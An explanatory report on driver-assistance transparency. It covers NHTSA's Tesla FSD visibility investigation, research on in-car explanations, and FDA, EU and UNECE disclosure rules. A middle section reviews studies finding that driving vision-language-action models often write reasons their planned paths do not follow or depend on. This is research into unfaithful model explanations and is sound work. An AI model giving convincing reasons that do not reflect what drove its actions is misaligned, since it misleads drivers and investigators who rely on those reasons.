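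NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 and raised it to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage, on 18 March 2026. The table compares NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) with the 2026 document of the same title, which opened the engineering analysis.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
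| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | Reacting appropriately to poor visibility | Detecting poor visibility and warning the driver |

The person who died was a pedestrian. The last row shows that NHTSA, which at first asked how the car drove in poor visibility, now mainly asks what information the car gave its driver.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes of the same kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

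Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA believes crashes may have been under-reported as a result. People outside the company can't easily check this. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the public investigation page were either fully redacted or requests by Tesla for redaction.

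### Tesla's answer

Tesla began to develop an update to the function on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash in November 2023. According to AP (2026), Tesla has told regulators that three of the nine crashes would not have occurred with the new software. NHTSA reports a weaker claim, that the update "may have affected" three of them. An earlier alert could affect a crash by preventing it or by only giving the driver time to brake a little. Even according to the stronger claim, the update would not have prevented the other six crashes.

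In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was also concerned that the function fails to detect poor visibility or warn properly "both as originally deployed and later updated".

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that a technical breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results. If the claim is right, the technique would probably help less in fog and dust than in glare, because fog and dust scatter much of the light before it reaches the camera.

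On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency asked, among other things, how many miles people drive with FSD on and how long the car takes to detect fog, alert the driver and hand over control. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still treated the investigation as open. The investigation could end in a recall, or NHTSA could close it without finding a defect.

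### Judging a picture by the picture itself

A driver can tell when a dirty windscreen is blocking his view because he knows roughly what the road should look like. A camera system has to detect the problem from the degraded image itself. An even pale grey above the road, for example, could be a cloudy sky over an empty road or a fog bank with a lorry in it, and the fog hides the details that would distinguish the two.

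The difference matters because it changes the meaning of an empty picture. Say there is a 10% chance of a vehicle within 150 metres, and the cameras detect such a vehicle 99% of the time in clear air but only 40% of the time in fog. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore false detections.) When the cameras detect nothing:

chance of an undetected vehicle = (0.10 × share missed) ÷ (0.10 × share missed + 0.90)

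In clear air, the system misses 1% of objects, and the chance that an object is present when the picture looks empty is about 0.1%, or one in 900. In fog, it misses 60%, and the chance rises to 6.25%, or one in 16. A system that hasn't detected the fog will still treat an empty picture as if the chance were one in 900, so it won't report low confidence.

A driver-assistance system can sometimes detect poor visibility from how late its cameras pick up an object. If they first pick up a lorry at 40 metres when they should have done so at 150, any warning based on that delay comes when the car is already within 40 metres of the lorry. This may partly explain why some of Tesla's alerts came only just before impact, though the public documents don't give the cause.

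To warn the driver earlier, a car needs evidence of poor visibility that doesn't depend on other vehicles coming into view. The camera image can provide some, such as the distance at which lane markings fade. A car can also calculate from the time, its position and its heading whether the sun is low and straight ahead, and it can get a local fog warning by radio.

A second kind of sensor would help too. Radar doesn't need light and works fairly well through fog, so if it detects an object where the camera doesn't, one of them is wrong and the system has reason to be cautious. Radar would not have been a complete answer. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford had both radar and cameras but registered a stopped car only from 15 metres away. AP notes that other companies' autonomous vehicles supplement their cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that Tesla's chief executive,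 Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as unnecessary. But Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents aren't public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla understood.

Even with good evidence, Tesla has to choose how much is enough to trigger an alert, a trade-off like Ford's with emergency braking. Low sun through a row of trees can dazzle a camera several times a minute, but a threshold strict enough to ignore it makes the system slower to respond to real fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the thresholds and the counts of correct and false detections. It has also asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

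### How much time a driver needs

A takeover request alerts the driver to take control. Drivers at Level 2 should be able to do so without one, but they can't see for themselves when the car's view has become worse than their own, and the purpose of degradation detection is to warn them of this.

Most measurements of takeover time come from simulators. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in single experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or another device. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put no time pressure on 26 drivers, the median was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, and the slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds.

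Those times end when the driver takes control, and the car still has to stop. At 70 mph (113 km/h), with braking at 7 m/s², the alert must come this long before the car would reach the obstacle:

| Time to take over | Latest alert | Distance from the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 s | 4.9 s | 154 m |
| 4.6 s | 6.8 s | 214 m |
| 6.1 s | 8.3 s | 261 m |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for an emergency, since people react faster when they see they must. However, when Gold and colleagues (2013) alerted drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle, those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally less well.

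In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, all three alerts would have to come before the obstacle was visible. At this speed, an alert triggered by a hazard would therefore come too late, so the fog itself has to trigger it.

A warning's content matters as much as its timing. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to avert the hazard themselves. A driver can learn from the alert's name, "FSD Degraded", that something is wrong with the system, but not what to do. A message such as "Cameras blinded by sun: brake for traffic ahead" would give both the reason and the action. In thick fog the driver may see no better than the cameras, so handing over the wheel at 70 mph solves little. The car should also slow down, which drivers would expect in fog and which would itself serve as a warning.

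According to NHTSA, Tesla changed this alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. This looks like a change for the worse. The 2019 meta-analysis found shorter takeover times with sound or vibration than with a visual request alone, and a driver who is watching the road, as drivers should, can easily miss a silent yellow message on the central screen. Tesla may have had a reason, perhaps that the old alert sounded too often. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers.

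### What drivers expect from a name

A driver who believes his car can handle fog has little reason to act on a mild warning about it. Some of that belief may come from the product's name. From May 2021, Tesla advertised its systems in California as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against the company. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars.

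The department agreed in December that the names were misleading and broke state law, but it softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot". Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla then kept both licences by no longer using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California.

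Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that the company argues the California DMV never proved that consumers were misled.

Some evidence suggests that names mislead people. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked about 2,000 drivers about five partial-automation systems, identified by name but not by make. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. Many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect years of publicity as well as the name itself. In an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, people expected more of a system called "AutonoDrive" than of the same system called "DriveAssist", but the researchers had also described "AutonoDrive" more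 favourably. Both studies measured what people believed, not how they drove, and neither tested the word "Supervised".

The word "supervised" is an improvement, but it conflicts with "full self-driving", and buyers have to work out which to take seriously. They may decide based on the company's other statements. NHTSA lists 15 and asks Tesla whether each is accurate and whether it suggests more automation than the car has. Tesla wrote on X that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while driving with a certain version, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The agency has also asked what Tesla knows about how well its customers understand the system's limits in poor visibility. In Tesla's defence, its website does state, though in a footnote, that the driver must actively supervise.

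Tesla sells the system under plainer names elsewhere. In China it switched to "Intelligent Assisted Driving" in March 2025, as Automotive World's *Tesla drops the FSD brand in China* reports. In Europe, where it is still seeking EU-wide approval, it has adopted "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections. According to UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections*, the new German page still largely repeats the American one, including the claim that the car can take its driver "almost anywhere" under supervision.

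### Katy: who is in control after an override?

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and went through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The speed limit was 30 mph. The weather was clear and it was still light, so poor visibility does not appear to have contributed.

First reports did not make clear which driver-assistance system was on. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) identify the system as FSD (Supervised). The driver had engaged it but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

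Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, had already described the override on X. He adds in The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) that the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the impact.

People can easily confuse overriding the system with switching it off. Elluswamy wrote that the driver overrode the system, but TTNews (2026) paraphrased him as saying that it wasn't engaged at the time of the crash. If a transport news outlet can confuse the two, drivers may well too.

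In many cars with partial automation, pressing the brake switches the system off, but pressing the accelerator only overrides its control of speed. The car keeps steering, and it resumes controlling speed when the driver releases the pedal. The driver may not realise that the car won't slow down for him while he is pressing the accelerator. The NTSB's findings don't show whether FSD was still steering in Katy.

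Even if the car was steering, it could hardly have helped. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right. Assuming a bend with a radius of 15 metres and tyres that can hold 0.8 g sideways, a car can make the turn at about 24 mph. At 70 mph it would need more than eight times as much grip. A driver who overrides the speed can therefore make the turn impossible, even if he expects the car to keep steering.

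Nobody has established what this driver expected. According to The Next Web, investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which might mean that he often hurried the car along. He might also have pressed the wrong pedal or, as he told police, been unconscious. Pedal data can't distinguish between these explanations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy News. The Next Web writes that the finding clears FSD in this crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

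The override makes FSD an unlikely cause of the speed in Katy. That crash therefore differs from the nine in poor visibility, where drivers may have thought the system was working properly when it wasn't. The question in Katy is whether the driver knew how much of the driving he had taken over. Cars could make this clearer with a plain message while the driver presses the accelerator, such as "You control the speed. The car will not brake", if this is true of the system.

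The Katy crash is also a reason to wait for the data after other crashes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends points out that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at the time of the crash.

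## Drivers told what the car is doing and why

Drivers have to take in messages from the car, such as a warning about blinded cameras, while watching the road. Experiments on what such messages should contain have mostly used simulators or videos, with cars that made no driving mistakes.

### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues had 64 students drive a simulator for about half an hour. The students steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian stepping into the road. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

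Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, while those who also heard why did so an average of 1.06 times. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing.

It is odd that a message about braking would affect steering. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made students feel that the car was in charge, so they became more passive in general. However, the groups differed only on steering out of six measures of driving, which included collisions and speeding. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one difference this strong about 6% of the time by chance.

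Students rated the car more highly, for example as more helpful and reliable, when the message included the reason. The combined message went with the best steering, but the paper reports that it also caused the most anxiety and annoyance. This last result is uncertain because the paper's printed averages contradict its description of the scale. The researchers recommend giving the combined message when safety is at stake and the reason alone otherwise.

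These students were already driving when the message came. A driver using partial automation has less to do and may be looking elsewhere. A message might therefore help that driver more, by bringing their attention back, or it might make them even more passive.

### When the car drives well but explains badly

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of wrong explanations. 232 people, with an average age of about 24, watched simulated videos of a fully automated car. They saw each of nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog, three times. The car drove identically and correctly every time, but the explanation it gave in speech and on the dashboard changed.

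For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. The third version also had the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
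| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half, although the driving had not changed. This reaction is sensible if the same system drives the car and explains its actions. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have misidentified the pedestrian, and its next mistake could be more serious. Confidence was also about half a point lower when the car wrongly announced an action that would have caused a crash.

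People were less comfortable relying on the car, and less willing to do so, in situations they rated as more dangerous. At a given level of danger, they were more willing to rely on it when the driving was difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. When the car gave a wrong reason, comfort fell more in difficult situations but less in dangerous ones, which is hard to explain. Danger and difficulty usually went together in the 24 situations the researchers analysed, so the study can't separate their effects very reliably.

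Participants saw every situation three times, which made the errors easy to spot. A driver hears one message and has no correct version to compare it with. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

Finally, the participants rated a car that needed no supervision. Losing some confidence in the car can help a driver who must supervise it if he then watches the road more closely, but it is harmful if it leads him to grab the wheel during a manoeuvre the car was handling well.

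### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong explanations

In the table below, an explanation counts as correct if it gives the real reason for the car's action, even when that reason is mistaken.

| Action | Explanation | Example | Likely effect on the driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | The car slows for a closed lane: "Slowing, lane closed ahead" | Lets the car continue |
| Right | Wrong | The car brakes for a pedestrian: "Braking, cyclist ahead" | Loses confidence and may take over needlessly |
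| Wrong | Right | The car brakes on an empty motorway because it has mistaken an overhead sign for an obstacle: "Braking, stationary object detected" | Sees only a sign and presses the accelerator |
| Wrong | Wrong | The car drifts left because it has mistaken a seam in the tarmac for a lane marking: "Moving left for merging traffic" | Sees merging traffic and lets the car drift |

The drifting car is the most dangerous of the four because its explanation is convincing. Without a message, the unexpected drift would alert the driver. The message gives him a reason to accept the drift, and what he sees on the road seems to confirm that reason. An absurd explanation would be safer, because he would notice that it didn't fit.

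Neither driving experiment included a case where the car did the wrong thing. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where explanations mostly failed to help clinicians reject wrong advice. Drivers have far less time than clinicians, but they can often check a message more easily. For example, they can see whether a pedestrian is crossing, though they can't check a message as vague as "adjusting to traffic conditions".

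Small differences in wording matter too. If a car has failed to detect a stopped vehicle, the message "Road clear" falsely reassures the driver, while "No vehicle detected" is accurate, so a driver who can see the vehicle knows to brake. A display that shows every vehicle the car has detected gives the same information continuously, but the driver must look away from the road to read it.

### Timing, form and load

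According to DBusiness' *Report trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only if they came before the car acted. This finding is useful to a company that wants people to accept automated cars, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a driver can trust a car more without supervising it any better.

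A message before the car acts gives the driver time to prepare or object. During the action, a message can still help the driver decide whether to intervene. A message afterwards comes too late for that, but it can improve the driver's understanding of how the car behaves. For example, a car that has braked for an overhead sign could tell the driver so once the road is quiet, and warn that it may happen again.

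Spoken messages take up much of the time available to the driver. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" lasts nearly three seconds and "Obstacle ahead" about one. If the voice starts a second before the car brakes, the short message ends as braking begins, but the long one continues for almost two more seconds. A three-second message would have taken up most of the roughly four seconds that the driver in San Antonio needed to react and stop.

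A chime or vibration takes a fraction of a second and reaches drivers who are looking elsewhere, which is probably why drivers respond faster to takeover requests that include one. But it does not explain why the car is alerting them. A display can show the reason for as long as they need it, provided they look at it. It therefore seems sensible to signal urgency with a sound, give the reason in two or three spoken words, and use a display for anything that can wait.

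There is less evidence on the best form for explanations than for alerts. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI coach taught people to drive a racing car in a simulator, with different kinds of information in spoken or visual form. Kaufman concludes that the form should suit the task and how much the learner can take in. However, learning to race is quite different from supervising a car on a long, dull motorway journey.

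Too many messages would make each one less useful. Suppose a car slows 60 times on the way to work, and only two of those slowdowns would surprise the driver. If the car announces all 60, the driver hears 58 unnecessary messages and soon stops listening, much as radiologists learned to dismiss most of the marks on mammograms. The car should save its messages for actions the driver wouldn't expect and for changes in what the driver has to do.

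A car has the most difficulty telling the driver about a problem when it fails to act when it should, because it has usually not detected anything. It can still show the fixed limits of its systems. For example, Ford's cars could display a small icon at speeds above 65 mph to indicate that cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

A driver can use perhaps one fact in a second or two. An engineer looking for a fault can spend days on the same event and wants to know what each sensor detected, how certain the system was and which other actions it considered. The record from the Philadelphia crash, which gave a confidence level of 0 for the stationary vehicle, was valuable to investigators but would have been useless as a message to the driver.

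Investigators also need a car's explanation to be accurate more than they need it to be readable. If the car stores a plausible reason that had no influence on its steering, that reason could lead them to the wrong fault. This is a practical problem for a new kind of driving software that writes a reason every time it plans a path.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path for the car. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes one sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane", then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

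These sentences are not reliable enough for carmakers to show to drivers. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 reasons that Alpamayo 1.5 gave, along with the paths it planned, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They counted a reason as reliable if it was true of the scene, proposed a safe action and made sense. Fifty of the 150 failed, mostly because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Reasons for keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

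In 26 of the 100 cases with a reliable reason, the planned path didn't follow it, so the reason was both reliable and followed in only 74 of the 150 cases. The researchers chose the scenes to cover many kinds of situation, so this share would probably be higher in ordinary traffic, where a car mostly keeps to its lane.

### Whether the written reason steers the car

A model's planned path can match its stated reason without depending on that reason. The model might plan the path directly from the images and separately write a sentence that fits it. The sentence would then not help predict what the model will do when the two differ. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) proposes that such models generally work this way. It reports, for example, that GPT-4o described a scene correctly but planned a path that followed false information in its text input.

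To test this, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text that a model had written, kept the images the same and let the model plan its path again. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift that a paraphrase caused:

effect of the meaning = shift after changing the meaning − shift after a paraphrase

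For comparison, they measured how far the path shifted when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift in metres for three models on the same real driving events. The second column shows how often the original path went to the side, left or right, that the model had stated.

| Model | Path went the stated way | Shift after changing the decision | Shift after deleting the text | Shift after blanking the cameras |
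| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA nearly always went in the direction given in its text, but changing the decision in that text affected its path less than removing the text did. The driving instruction it receives with the images may produce both the stated direction and the path. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to the meaning of its text, but changing the decision still had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

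Both Alpamayo models went in the stated direction only about half the time, no better than chance. This may exaggerate the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended. Yu and colleagues point out that a bend in the road can look like a lane change if you look only at the coordinates. A car that nudges right on a road that bends left may still end up further left.

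*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Uber, found a similar contrast between matching and influence in another model, ORION. The model usually acted in line with its text, and the text influenced its planned path, but evidently not through its meaning. When the researchers gave ORION a text that had made it brake earlier, its planned distance over three seconds fell by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and the single word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres).

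Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, responded to the meaning of the text in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. On an empty simulated road, a false sentence about a car ahead made it travel about 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. However, the simulator's images differed from the model's training data, which probably made it rely more on the text, so the researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *CausalDriveBench* that contradictory reasons did not change the model's path, but they tested this on only one scene. On balance, Alpamayo 1.5's reasons probably have some influence on its path, but usually much less than the images do.

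Small changes to the images can also cause a mismatch between a model's actions and its stated reasons. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which such changes altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, in some cases causing collisions, while its stated reasons stayed the same. A driver reading those reasons would have had no hint that anything had changed. A convincing explanation for a wrong action is dangerous, but no driver took part in any of these model tests.

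Developers can train models to give more consistent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after training that rewarded better driving. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model using scores from a second program, which checked whether the model's description of the scene, reasoning and path agreed. This made the reasons more consistent and the model more responsive to rare situations, such as a fallen tree in its lane.

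But as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove that the reason produced the path. If a model still plans its path separately, training for agreement could make its wrong explanations more convincing.

Engineers can already use disagreement between a car's stated reason and its path to help find unsafe paths. Among the 100 reliable reasons in the study by Yu and colleagues, seven of the 26 paths that departed from the reason were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that followed it. The researchers built a program that compares each path with the stated reason and the lanes on a map. It caught most of the unsafe departures, but false alarms were common, and it can't catch an unsafe path that agrees with its reason. With fewer false alarms, a car could use a check like this to slow down or alert the driver, who wouldn't need to read the reason.

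## What regulators require a system to tell its user

Ford's adaptive cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford's manual did not mention this, and no federal rule specifically required it to. By contrast, a company that sells mammography software in the United States must list the situations in which the software may fail. The rules for diagnostic software mostly concern what clinicians can find out about it, while American rules for cars mostly concern what the car must do. European rules for cars cover both what the car must do and what the driver can find out about it.

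### Advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or raw signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
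2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations but does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes all software that analyses scans. FDA names computer-aided detection and diagnosis as examples, so a program that marks nodules is a device no matter how well it explains its marks. Its maker normally needs FDA's permission to sell it. For many programs that mark suspicious areas, a federal regulation on "medical image analyzers" also sets out what the labelling must contain, including the situations in which the program may fail or perform worse than expected, such as when image quality is poor or when it is used on certain groups of patients.

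A program that works from a radiologist's written findings can still be exempt from regulation. FDA counts a summary such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" as medical information that an exempt program may use. An error can therefore pass from a regulated program to an exempt one. If the image software misses a nodule and the radiologist doesn't notice, a second program may apply sound logic to an incomplete list of findings. A doctor who reviews that logic won't find the mistake, because the error is in the list.

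To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the program is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. They should describe the test results in enough detail for a clinician to judge the program's limits, including patient groups for which its performance is untested or varies widely. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. FDA also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

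Programs for urgent decisions don't meet this condition because the clinician probably wouldn't have time to check the basis for their recommendations. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test may be exempt from the device rules, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours may not be.

The fourth condition for the exemption is that the software is intended to let clinicians check its advice, but they may not do so. In the experiments on written reasons and heat maps, clinicians often accepted wrong advice even when they could see an explanation. A program can therefore meet the condition and still lead many of its users to accept wrong advice.

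### A looser reading in 2026

FDA treats a list of options as support for a decision, but a single specific answer as a directive, which fails the third condition. Under a policy in place since January 2026, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For example, FDA says a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may give just one if the alternatives are highly improbable.

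This exception depends on the program being right about the alternatives. If it wrongly dismisses them, the physician sees only one diagnosis when she needs to see others. But FDA's preference for lists had little experimental support either. In the study by Spitzer's group, a list of five diagnoses did more harm than a single answer when the top diagnosis was wrong, although this result came from few cases.

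Lawyers disagree about how large the revision is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental and notes that FDA now deals with automation bias under the fourth condition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA did not ask for public comment first. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous version, from 2022, argued that FDA had discouraged companies from developing new software by imposing conditions with no basis in the statute.

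The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate devices that rely on generative AI, such as language models. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper that creates no requirements but proposes matching scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. The discussion paper also suggests modelling tests of these devices on physician training.

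### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most diagnostic software in its high-risk category, because EU law on medical devices already requires an independent body to assess it. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the system's accuracy or endanger people's health. They go to the "deployer", which is usually the hospital, so a radiologist sees them only if the hospital passes them on.

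Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override it or decide not to use it. Makers must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making users aware of automation bias is a fairly weak remedy for it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid could fail, and nearly all of them still followed some of its wrong instructions. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong answers users may accept. A maker could try to comply by adding a paragraph on automation bias to its training material, but a hospital would learn far more if the maker measured how many of the system's errors radiologists catch.

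The EU has postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. EU medical device law still requires a device's instructions to include warnings and any remaining risks.

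Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* also lists vehicles among the Annex I products, but the Act affects them differently. Medical devices are in Section A of the annex, where the high-risk duties apply directly. Cars are in Section B, and Article 2 exempts products in that section from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under vehicle law. The Act's August 2028 deadline therefore won't by itself require carmakers to tell drivers anything new.

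### What partial automation must show European drivers

Europe instead regulates partial automation through *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common vehicle rules. An official authority must approve a system under the regulation before the maker can sell cars with it.

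In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE (2024) describes drivers as people who "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the road and the system. But the regulation also requires makers to help them do this:

- **Displays.** The driver must be able to see whether the system is active or on standby. The car must also inform him about its manoeuvres and alert him when it detects that it has reached one of its limits.
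- **Driver monitoring.** The system must check whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as where he is looking and whether he is holding the wheel. If he isn't, it must issue increasingly urgent requests and, if he still doesn't respond, bring the car to a stop.
- **Information on limits.** Besides the manual, the maker must provide clear and easily accessible information about what the system can do, where its limits are and what the driver has to do.
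- **Marketing.** The maker must not present the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities.

The regulation also has a chapter on monitoring the systems once they are in use, so a carmaker can't just wait for reports of crashes, as Ford did.

The duty to alert a driver to one of the system's limits works only if the car detects that limit. A car can always measure its own speed, but it may not detect fog.

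In January 2026, government delegates endorsed amendments to the regulation that allow a car to start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, without the driver's explicit confirmation. The driver may take his hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road-safety campaign group, criticises the amendments. Confirming each manoeuvre is a nuisance, but it ensures that the driver knows what the car is about to do. Without it, he depends more on the display or has to work out the manoeuvre from the car's movement.

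GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a further proposal, from April 2026, that would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without prompting the driver to hold the wheel. Monitoring would then depend mostly on the camera, which in the two Fords classified the drivers as attentive just before they crashed.

### An American rule for brakes but none for watching drivers

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. None of those standards sets performance requirements for driver monitoring, so the NTSB has asked NHTSA to write some. NHTSA can still act when it believes a system is defective. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. But such investigations usually begin after crashes, and each applies to only one maker's system.

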